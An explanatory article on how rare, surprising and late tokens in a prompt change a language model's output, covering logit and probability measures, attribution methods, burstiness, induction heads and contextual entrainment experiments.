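# Rare, Surprising and Recent Tokens in a Prompt: How Much They Steer a Language Model's Output, and Why

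## What it means for a token to steer an output

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Every word of the prompt feeds into those probabilities, but a single word can change the output much more than a long passage does.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B correctly and confidently completes the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put the single word "Asia" in front of that sentence. The probability of "Asia" as the answer rose, even though the prompt contained no claim that Greece is in Asia. Even an unrelated word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely as an answer when it appears in the prompt. Niu and colleagues call this tendency contextual entrainment.

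"Asia" could have this effect for several reasons. Its meaning could be responsible, since the question asks for a continent and the word names one. Its position just before the question could also matter. The word may also be surprising, because a lone noun is an odd way to begin a text. Rarity is an unlikely explanation here, since the word is not rare. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what the model computes. It also requires deciding how to measure "went up", and that decision matters more than one might expect.

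### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a token as typically a word, part of a word or a character, depending on how the text is split. Common words tend to be one token each. Rarer words are often split into several tokens, and these may be common fragments such as "un", "der" and "stand". A rare word therefore need not contain a rare token, so researchers studying rarity have to specify whether they varied the rarity of words or of tokens, and which token of a split word they measured. When Niu and colleagues ask for the capital of Nigeria, for example, the correct token is "Abu", the first piece of "Abuja".

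For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Europe", "Asia" and "yellow", with logits 5, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. Now let something in the prompt add 2 to the logit of "Asia". Its probability becomes 26.8%, and "Europe" drops to 72.7% although its own logit has not moved. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a gain for one token is a loss for the rest.

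Logits are not constrained in this way, but adding 1 to all of them leaves the output unchanged, so only the gaps between them matter. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average gap of about 3.5 in a task where GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has to prefer one of two names. A gap of that size makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.5} \approx 33$).

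An answer usually has more than one token. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer (*ContextCite*, 2024). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so much of the literature reports log-probabilities.

### One attention head, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and update it through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token's vector to another's. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of 32 layers.

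Consider one head at the last token of the Greece prompt, "of", where the model has to produce an answer. The head multiplies the vector at "of" by a learned matrix, which gives a query: roughly, a description of what would be useful at this point. A second matrix turns the vector of every token so far into a key, a description of what that token has to offer. The head multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results, which gives each token a score. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one. A third matrix produces a value for each token, the content to copy, and the head sums the values in proportion to their weights. In symbols, for a position $i$ and the positions $j$ up to and including it:

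$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, $d$ is the number of entries in a query, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_O$ is a final matrix that converts the result back to the format of the token vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the scores were 3 for "Asia", 1 for "Greece" and 0 for "continent", the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, ignoring the other tokens, so most of what the head passes on would come from "Asia".

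Whether this makes "Asia" a more likely answer depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$. Through them, the copied content may raise the logit for "Asia", lower it, or barely change it, so the attention weight alone is a poor measure of influence.

Every component, including this head, adds its output to the vector at "of", and the model computes its logits from the total. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, write out this total for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 as a sum of 1,057 terms, with one for the token's initial vector, 1,024 for the attention heads and 32 for the feed-forward blocks between the layers of heads. Because the contributions are summed, each component adds a definite amount to a logit, up to a final rescaling, before softmax converts the logits nonlinearly into probabilities. This is the main reason why researchers who study mechanisms prefer logits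 to probabilities.

### Rare, surprising, distinctive, late

A word can be rare, odd, striking or recent, and it can have any one of these properties with little of the others. People who notice that a word has dominated an output tend to use the four terms more or less interchangeably.

Corpus frequency is how often a token occurs in a large body of text. It belongs to the token and is the same in every prompt. Surprisal depends on the place where the token stands. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the usual definition:

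$$S(t_n) = -\log p(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9, using natural logarithms. A segment is distinctive if its subject differs clearly from that of the surrounding text. A segment is late if it is near the end of the prompt, regardless of the date of anything it mentions.

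A token can be rare without being surprising, out of place or recent. The word "triphosphate" is rare in ordinary text, but near the start of a long biochemistry chapter it is nearly certain to follow "adenosine", it fits its surroundings, and much text comes after it.

A word can be surprising without being rare. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) opens with a pair of sentences from research on reading, in which a hiker's feet are cold and wet and he will never again buy a cheap pair of "boots" or, in the other version, "jeans". "Jeans" is a common word and fits the topic of outdoor clothing, but few readers expect it here. If the sentence came at the start of a long prompt, the word would not be recent either.

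Distinctive meaning is harder to isolate. Suppose the first page of a guide to income tax says, "as the nursery rhyme has it, Mary had a little lamb". The rhyme is unrelated to tax, but its words are common, and after the first one or two each is easy to predict. A change of subject nearly always raises surprisal where it begins, so the separation between distinctive meaning and surprisal is almost never complete. Late position is easy to isolate. A letter that closes with "Thank you for your time" ends with common, expected and unremarkable words.

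In real text, rarer words also tend to have higher surprisal. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, computed the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorical words in their sentences, using eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. Where a word had several tokens, they added up the tokens' surprisals. They measured frequency by counting how often the same sequence of tokens occurs in Pythia's training data, and also used a general frequency list for English. The rank correlation between surprisal and rarity lay between 0.40 and 0.61, and was weaker in the larger models. It reached 0.95 in the smallest model very early in training, presumably because the model had learned little beyond how common each word is. Sorting words by the surprisal of a small or barely trained model therefore also sorts them by rarity.

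Word frequency and surprisal overlap only partly, though. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) isolates the part of surprisal that comes from grammatical structure and finds no correlation between it and word frequency (r = −0.021). *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports separate effects of surprisal and frequency in eye-tracking data from 45 readers of Chilean Spanish (some 46,000 observations). Less expected words took longer to read when frequency and word length were held constant, and rarer words took longer when surprisal was held constant. The study measured reading time, not influence on a language model's output, but its results mean that neither frequency nor surprisal can replace the other as a measure.

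### Adding, deleting, replacing, switching off

A segment's influence is the change in the model's output distribution caused by adding the segment to the prompt, removing it or replacing it. Each edit measures something slightly different.

Adding is what Niu and colleagues did with "Asia". Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, write the effect on a token $t$ as a difference of logits, with the context and without it:

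$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \varnothing)$$

Adding a segment to an already complete prompt shows how the segment affects the output. But the addition also makes the prompt longer and changes how it begins, so some of the effect may come from adding any text at all.

Deletion starts from the full prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) divides the context into contiguous pieces, such as sentences, paragraphs or documents, and leaves out one at a time. The score of a piece $c_i$, in the notation of *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), is the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ to a query $X$ when that piece is missing from the context $C$:

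$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

Scoring each piece of a prompt by deleting it and rerunning the model takes one run per piece, which means many runs if the pieces are single tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that estimates all the scores with a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error, not the prompt's length. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how stable the model's output is under deletions, and the paper tests the algorithm on a small retrieval task.

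Deletion can give misleading scores, which is a bigger problem than the compute it takes. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so both copies will look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same problem for the parts of a model: if either of two parts is enough on its own, breaking one has no visible effect. Deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical, and the score then includes the effect of the broken grammar.

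Replacing tokens keeps the prompt whole. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They compared this with a common alternative, adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and found signs that noise disrupts the model more broadly. In a clean prompt, certain heads in GPT-2 put on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, while with replacement they kept their usual pattern with the names exchanged. However, replacement shows only the effect of the difference between two segments. Replacing one landmark with another can reveal what depends on which landmark is named, but not what depends on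 a landmark being named at all.

Switching off parts of a model while keeping the prompt fixed tests which parts contribute to an effect. Niu and colleagues found 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed to the effect of distracting context on questions about capital cities. Normally, a distracting context raised the average logit of the distracting word from 8.75 to 12.99. With the output of those 36 heads set to zero, the same context raised it from 7.87 to 8.01. Switching off any 36 heads might have had the same effect, so such a result needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison on six models, measuring how much a sentence's log-probability rises when the prompt already contains it. The rise averaged 2.02 per token with all heads active, 2.01 with randomly chosen heads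 switched off, and 1.11 with an equal number of heads they had selected beforehand switched off.

When a head's output is set to exactly zero, the later layers may receive a value they rarely meet, so some researchers substitute the head's average output or its output from a different prompt. Other heads may also take over part of the work of those that are switched off, which makes the test understate the role of the switched-off heads. And a part that is necessary for an effect need not be sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda copy activity from an altered prompt into a normal run to find which parts are necessary, and from the normal run into the altered one to find which are sufficient.

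### How the measure can create the effect

To measure how much an added segment affects a token, we have to reduce the token's probabilities before and after the addition to one number. Suppose the segment raises token A from 0.00001 to 0.001 and token B from 0.10 to 0.40. It affected A more if we measure the ratio of the two probabilities, but B more if we measure the difference.

| Measure | Token A | Token B |
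|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 100 times | 4 times |
| Probability difference | +0.00099 | +0.30 |
| Change in log-odds | +4.6 | +1.8 |
| KL divergence | 0.004 | 0.31 |

A rose far more than B as a ratio, but in absolute terms A hardly moved and B gained thirty percentage points. A is ahead again in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, but by a smaller margin. The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one whole distribution lies from another. Here it measures how far the split between "this token" and "anything else" afterward lies from the split before, and B's value is more than eighty times A's. A writer could therefore use the first row to show that improbable tokens respond most to context, or the second to show the opposite, without making an arithmetic error.

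Rarity can appear to matter even when two tokens' logits rise by the same amount. With everything else fixed, adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.00001 raises that probability to about 0.00007, or 7.4 times its original value. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.10 raises it to 0.45, which is 4.5 times its original value and an increase of 35 percentage points. The rarer token therefore appears more affected when measured by ratio and less affected when measured by difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

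A token's starting probability also limits the ratio by which it can rise. A token at 0.10 can become at most ten times as probable, while one at 0.00001 can rise by a factor of up to 100,000. Niu and colleagues report that distracting tokens typically start between 0.00001 and 0.001 and that context can multiply their probability by 10 to 100. The logits rise too, so the effect is real, but multiples that large are possible only for tokens that start out improbable. Such tokens need not be rare words, since "promotion" is a common noun but a poor answer to a question about Greece.

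Log-odds remove this distortion. Wang and colleagues prove that raising one logit by an amount $c$, with the others fixed, raises that token's log-odds by exactly $c$, whatever the starting point. They chose the measure because the alternatives can barely change near the ends of the scale, even when the logit changes a lot. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires raising its logit by 9.22, yet its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits can also reveal a component that pushes down an answer whose probability is already near zero, when softmax would show only a change from one near-zero probability to another.

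No single number fully measures how much a token steers an output. A change in log-odds can come from a higher logit for the token or from lower logits for other tokens. A large change can also have no practical effect. Token A, for example, still appears in only one output in a thousand after its hundredfold rise. Logits or log-odds are better for studying the mechanism, while the probability difference and a count of how often the answer changes are closer to what a user will see. The count misses any shift too small to change which answer comes first.

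The choice of measure has changed published conclusions about which tokens matter. Zhang and Nanda restored GPT-2 XL's activity at different tokens of a name such as "The Eiffel Tower" and compared the effect at the last token with the effect at the middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured as a difference between two logits. When they corrupted the name with noise instead of replacing it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more by the first measure and less by the second.

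Katz notes that models spread probability over surface variants of a word, such as "Paris" with or without a leading space, or in capitals. Measuring the probability of only one variant of the answer may miss a rise in another.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A test of whether rare words as such have more influence than common ones needs to compare words with similar meanings, such as "physician" and "doctor". Comparing "axolotl" with "animal" would not isolate the effect of rarity, because "axolotl" also narrows the subject far more, and a model that made good use of meaning would respond to it more strongly even if rarity played no part. No pair of synonyms is perfect ("physician" suggests a more formal text), so the test needs many pairs, whose other differences may cancel out.

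Length has to match in tokens rather than words, because a rare word often splits into several tokens, each of which gives an attention head another position to copy from. Output length matters too, because the log-probability of a longer answer sums more terms. Liu and Chu divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, so that a ten-token sentence does not look more affected than a two-token one merely because it is longer.

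Experiments should counterbalance position by putting each segment in each place equally often. Heimersheim and Nanda list the simplest version, which changes "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" while the rest of the sentence keeps their roles the same. The experiments with "Asia" lack this control. Niu and colleagues, and later Kukreja and colleagues, always put the context directly before the question. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open how much of the effect comes from a word being in the prompt at all and how much from it being near the end.

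The last control is a random-token baseline, which measures the effect of a word unrelated to the question. Niu and colleagues drew their random words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. The sampling method matters when studying rarity, because words drawn from running text are mostly common, while words drawn from a vocabulary list are mostly rare. The baseline also varies between models, so it has to be measured for each one. Kukreja and colleagues tested seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, a family of older open models, and found that a random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and by 1.97 in the largest. A false statement about the subject of the question ("The capital of Germany is Munich") raised the logit of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest and 2.30 in the largest. The words differ between the two conditions, so subtracting one figure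 from the other gives only a rough comparison. Still, the false statement had almost twelve times the effect of a random word in the smallest model, but only about 1.2 times the effect in the largest.

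## Why a rare word can say more about what follows

Suppose a medical note begins "The patient took", and the next word is either "water" or "digoxin", a heart drug. "Digoxin" narrows down the rest of the note much more than "water" does, so a model whose output changes more after "digoxin" may simply be predicting well. Accurate prediction could therefore explain some of the large effects of rare words. Probability theory also limits how large such effects can get.

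### The surprisal ceiling

Write $c$ for the text so far, $x$ for the next word and $y$ for some later event, such as the appearance of "heart" in the next few sentences. While the next word is still open, the probability of $y$ is an average over two cases, one where $x$ comes next and one where something else does:

$$p(y \mid c) = p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid x, c) + p(\text{not } x \mid c)\,p(y \mid \text{not } x, c)$$

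The last term cannot be negative, so $p(y \mid c)$ is at least $p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid x, c)$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid c)} \le \frac{1}{p(x \mid c)}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is $-\log p(x \mid c)$, which is the surprisal of $x$. A word can therefore raise the log-probability of anything that comes later by at most its own surprisal.

A word with probability 0.05 can make a later word at most 20 times as likely. For a word with probability 0.00001, the limit is 100,000 times. Suppose these are the probabilities of "water" and "digoxin", and "heart" starts with a 1% chance of appearing. "Water" can raise that chance to at most 20%. "Digoxin" might raise it to 50%, which is a factor of 50 and still far below its limit. No word could raise the chance by more than a factor of 100, since it starts at 1%.

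Most rare words stay far below their ceiling. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio on the left equals $p(x \mid y, c) / p(x \mid c)$, so $x$ reaches the ceiling only if $y$ never occurs without $x$. A misspelling such as "teh" may be as improbable as the name of a drug, and so have as high a ceiling, but the text after it continues much as it would have after "the".

The ceiling applies only to increases in probability. If "won" and "lost" are equally likely in a match report, "lost" can at most double the probability that "defeat" appears later, but it can cut the probability of "celebrated" to almost zero. The ceiling depends on a word's surprisal, not its corpus frequency, so it is barely above 1 for a rare but predictable word such as "triphosphate" after "adenosine".

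The inequality compares $x$ with the average alternative, weighted by how likely each alternative was, but experiments usually delete $x$ or replace it with one particular word. The limit doesn't apply to those experiments, so a large effect from deleting a word doesn't show that the word was surprising. Suppose a worksheet contains single-digit multiplications, and every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely after "7 ×". Before the second digit appears, the answer has a 10% chance of being 56. Once "8" appears, the chance is 100%, a tenfold rise, which is exactly the ceiling for a digit with probability 0.1. If the "8" is then deleted from the finished prompt, leaving "7 × =", a model might well give 56 a probability of 0.001, and the measured effect of "8" would be a thousandfold.

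A model that responds too strongly to a rare word still can't exceed this ceiling, because the inequality holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including a badly trained model's. We therefore have to look at what follows rare words in real text to find out whether a strong response is correct.

### Words that come in bursts

Often the word that a rare word makes most likely is the same word again. Content words tend to cluster: an article either mentions a person several times or does not mention them at all. The usual name for this is burstiness. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured it in newswire from the Associated Press by cutting each article in half. For each word he compared how often it occurs in second halves overall with how often it occurs there when the first half already contains it. These are some of his figures for 1990, with the ratios worked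 out from them:

| Word | In any second half | If the first half has it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 1,500 |
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 90 |
| hostages | 0.015 | 0.56 | 37 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 | 23 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 3 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 3 |

Church's counts for "hostages" illustrate the ceiling. The word occurred in the first half of 1,143 articles out of 78,487, or about 1.5%, so its appearance there could make any later event at most 69 times as likely. It made the word 37 times as likely to appear in the second half. The increase was below the ceiling because only 638 of the 1,195 second halves with "hostages" came after a first half that also had it. For Aristide, the Haitian politician, the ceiling was about 1,700 if his name was as common in first halves as in second halves, and the actual increase was about 90% of that.

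Church's subtitle illustrates the finding with Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler. Church estimates the chance that an article mentions Noriega at least once at about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be 0.006 squared, or one article in 28,000. He estimates the actual chance at about three quarters of 0.006, or one article in 220.

Church found with two estimation methods that the probability of a second mention hardly depends on how rare the word is, after smoothing the unstable counts for very rare words. A first mention must therefore raise a rare word's probability by a much larger factor than a common word's. If two words both have a 50% chance of recurring, and one starts at 1% and the other at 0.01%, the first becomes 50 times as likely and the second 5,000 times. Their log-odds rise by 4.6 and 9.2. These figures are for half-articles, while a language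 model predicts one token at a time, but the same reasoning suggests that an accurate model should raise a rare word's logit more after its first mention.

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally frequent, but a first mention raises the chance of another far more for "Kennedy". Church concludes that the effect depends more on a word's content than on its frequency: it is strong for surnames and technical terms and weak for function words, clichés and ordinary first names. Search engines commonly gave more weight to rarer query words on the assumption that rare words carry more content. Church's figures support that assumption as a rough tendency but show that it can fail badly for individual words.

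Engineers working on speech recognition had already put burstiness to use in cache language models. Such a model keeps a store of recent words and mixes two estimates of a word's probability, a local one from the store and a global one from a large corpus:

$$P(w) = \lambda P_{\text{local}}(w) + (1 - \lambda) P_{\text{global}}(w)$$

With a store of 200 words and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single recent mention adds 0.0005 to a word's probability. A word with a global probability of 0.00001 becomes 51 times as likely. One with a global probability of 0.01 falls to 0.0095, because the mixing removes 0.001, which is more than the mention adds. Even this simple method raises the probability of rare words most, by ratio. But it treats "Kennedy" and "except" alike, and Church doubts that an additive cache can reproduce either the size of the real effect or its independence from frequency.

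Related words also become more likely, though by a smaller amount. Church used the first half of each article as a search query and collected "neighbours", words that occurred in the best-matching documents but not in the first half. In the 1991 newswire, "peace" appeared in 50% of second halves when the first half contained it, in 6.2% when it was only a neighbour, and in 0.9% when it was neither. In one article whose first half mentioned Boeing, notices and cuts, the method gave "laid-off" about 35 times its baseline probability, although the word had not yet occurred. The method did badly on round-ups of the day's or year's news, where the second half is almost never about the same subject as the first, and the same problem arises when a prompt changes subject.

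### Training for likelihood

Training adjusts a language model's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. If words in real text tend to recur, a model that raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the text will do better in training. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that this is why models so readily repeat what is in the prompt.

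They first used more than 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, in windows of 1,024 tokens, to estimate how likely a token is to come next when it has already occurred once, twice and so on in the window. The more often it had occurred, the more likely it was to come next. Some of this trend may arise because a token that has already occurred ten times in a window is probably a common one, and common tokens are likely to come next anyway. Church's comparison avoids this problem by measuring each word against its own base rate.

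The second check was a training experiment with small models of 267 million parameters. Each model read the first 768 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and learned to predict the remaining 256. In one version, Yan and colleagues masked every token in the first part that occurred again in the second. In another they masked the same number of tokens at random, and in a third they masked nothing. The first version ended with a higher loss, meaning worse predictions, than the other two, so recurring tokens are unusually useful for prediction. But the experiment does not fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of topic, because a word that recurs is often also the word that best identifies the subject of a passage. For example, masking "digoxin" would make both later uses of "digoxin" and related words such as "heart" harder to predict.

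Trained models tend strongly to repeat text. With LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to nearly 1. The tendency grew with model size in these tests, as expected if larger models learn the regularities of their training text more fully.

A pattern that helps a model predict its training text can make it less accurate in use. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions preceded by five worked examples. When the correct answer to all five examples was D, the model got 77.2% of the questions whose answer was D, compared with 59.5% when the examples were balanced. On the other questions, its score fell from 64.4% to 58.1%. Five D's in a row would be a fair reason to expect another in ordinary text, but not in this test, because the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly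 over the four letters.

### Rare items and learning from the prompt

Burstiness may also help explain how models learn to use their prompts. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task or an association from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines which properties of the training data produce this ability.

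Chan and colleagues used images instead of text, from a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A transformer was given eight drawings, each followed by a number as its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times among the eight. In other sequences, the characters were chosen at random. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or read them from the sequence. To see which it had learned, they tested it on characters that were not in its training data, with newly assigned labels, so memorised labels could not help.

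As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, the models got better at reading labels off the sequence and worse at remembering labels from training. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had a similar effect. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of rare characters. It also required a transformer. Recurrent networks, an older design, never did better than chance at it, even with the same number of parameters and the same data.

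In most of these experiments, the models either memorised labels or read them from the sequence, but did not do both well. They did both when the frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the item at rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at about 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the models memorised the ten most common characters and could still read the labels of new ones from the sequence. They never memorised the rare characters, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This suggests why rare words might train a model to use its context. The weights hold little useful information about a rare word, but if the word comes in bursts, the context often holds the answer.

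Later work has made rarity look less essential. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three collections of photographs and found that burstiness alone did not produce in-context learning, which appeared once the sequence contained exact copies of the image in question. On the handwritten characters, a single exact copy was enough, without any further burstiness. Text is full of exact copies, since the word "digoxin" looks the same each time. Bratulić and colleagues also think that having many characters helps because it makes memorising harder. With 200 to 600 characters, their models began to read labels off the sequence only when the researchers swapped some labels at random, which made memory less reliable without adding any characters.

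In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied a setting closer to ordinary language modelling. They looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of web pages, varying how often tokens recurred and how reliably a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. Both affected whether induction heads formed, but reliability had more than twice the effect. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed at every level of reliability except the two lowest, 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, they never formed, however often tokens recurred.

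Aoyama and colleagues then compared Zipfian text with text in which word frequencies were uniform or followed a bell curve. The shape of the distribution mattered only in borderline cases. When recurrence was 0.1 and reliability 0.3, induction heads formed only with a Zipfian distribution, and only if the words also fell into categories. When both values were 0.9, they formed with all three distributions, provided each word depended on the one before. A long tail of rare words can therefore help a model learn to copy, but it isn't necessary. Researchers still treat the tail as part of a realistic set-up, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes both long-tailed frequencies and burstiness in its training data.

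All of these experiments concern what a model learns during training. None measured how much a rare word in a prompt changes a trained model's output compared with a common word of similar meaning.

### Predictions and gaps

If models react strongly to rare words because doing so helps them predict text, rare words should cause larger changes than common ones on average, measured by ratio or log-odds. The increases in probability should go mainly to the word itself and to related words, as they did with "peace" and "laid-off". A surname and a word like "except" should differ widely in influence even when they have the same surprisal. The inverse frequency effect, in which a rarer example of a grammatical structure primes that structure more strongly, might also fit, if a first use in real text raises the chance of another use more for rarer structures.

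An accurate predictor would also stop being influenced by a rare word once the rest of the prompt made clear what should come next, but models do not reliably do this. When Niu and colleagues put "Promotion" in front of the sentence about Greece, the word became more likely as the name of a continent. Burstiness is a reason to expect "promotion" again somewhere in the document, but not where a continent's name belongs. Random strings of tokens also become more likely when the prompt repeats them, which is even harder to justify from the statistics of ordinary text.

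One possible reply is that models learn a cruder rule than the data would support. Making every word that has already occurred more likely improves predictions on average, and an occasional small error after "the continent of" adds very little to the training loss. This is plausible, and Yan and colleagues likewise suppose that models generalise from simple repetition to longer phrases and more distant connections. But if we accept this explanation, we can no longer claim that the reaction is correct. It also doesn't explain how large the error should be, or why a random word raised its own logit more in the largest model than in the smallest in Kukreja and colleagues' tests. A better predictor ought to have learned where the rule does not apply.

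## How words in the prompt become more likely in the output

When a sequence from the prompt starts again, induction heads can make the model repeat the word that came next. Researchers understand this mechanism fairly well. In contextual entrainment, a word becomes more likely because it appeared in the prompt, even if no sequence repeats. Many experiments on entrainment use prompts in which induction heads can also act, so their results often mix the two effects.

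### Induction heads step by step

Suppose a letter mentions "Mrs Okafor" near the start and reaches "Mrs" again a few paragraphs later. A good model should now give "Okafor" a high probability, even if the name was rare in its training data. Treating the name as one token for simplicity, a transformer can do this with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Okafor" attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the vector at "Okafor". The vector now carries the information that "Mrs" came immediately before.
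2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" produces a query that matches keys with this record. "Okafor" has such a key, so it gets most of the attention weight.
3. The value and output matrices of the induction head copy the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Okafor".

The general pattern is that A B … A leads to B, even when the text is nonsense. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", and the model predicts "struction". They cite earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that this kind of copying depends little on meaning or token statistics.

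The rarity of A could still matter. If the letter also mentions Mrs Lindqvist and Mrs Park, the later "Mrs" matches three keys and the attention splits between three surnames. An unusual first name would probably match only one earlier occurrence. This is a reason to expect more reliable copying after a rare word, but not to expect that rare words themselves are copied more.

### Copying without a repeated sequence

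Putting "Promotion" in front of "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" raises the logit of "Promotion", even though neither "They" nor "are" occurs before the word for an induction head to match.

Niu and colleagues built such prompts from LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations. Each fact links a source (Canada) to a target (Ottawa) by a relation (capital). They dropped relations that were too obscure for their models, such as the archenemies of superheroes, and reported results for 16 relations. A related context states a fact from the same relation as the question, an irrelevant context states one from a different relation, and a random context is a single word. They ran up to 100,000 combinations per relation and type of context on five models: GPT-2 XL, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained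 further to follow instructions.

The averages for Llama-3.1-8B, without and then with the context, were:

| Context | Example | Logit of distracting token | Probability of distracting token | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.005 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
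| Random | Promotion | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

An irrelevant context multiplied the distracting token's average probability by 30, and a random word multiplied it by 10. The distracting token's logit rose in all five models. With random words, the logit rose by between 1.44 in GPT-2 XL and 4.33 in the instruction-tuned Llama, so instruction tuning does not remove the effect.

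These increases rarely bring a word close to overtaking the correct answer. After a random word, the correct answer's logit was still 8.3 higher on average than the random word's, and a gap of that size makes the correct answer about 4,000 times as probable.

Related contexts even helped the model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, the top completions changed to "Spanish" and similar words. Across all questions about national languages, related contexts raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.23 to 0.56. The context made clear what kind of answer the question required, though it did not contain the answer.

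However, related contexts don't isolate entrainment well. In "bananas are white … They are", "white" already follows an earlier "are", so an induction head can contribute. Random words give a cleaner test. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier matching token from prompts but kept the copied token, its position and the end of the prompt the same. Copying became weaker but did not stop. The heads that still copied could also use a matching token when there was one. Induction and entrainment are therefore different behaviours, but some of the same heads produce both.

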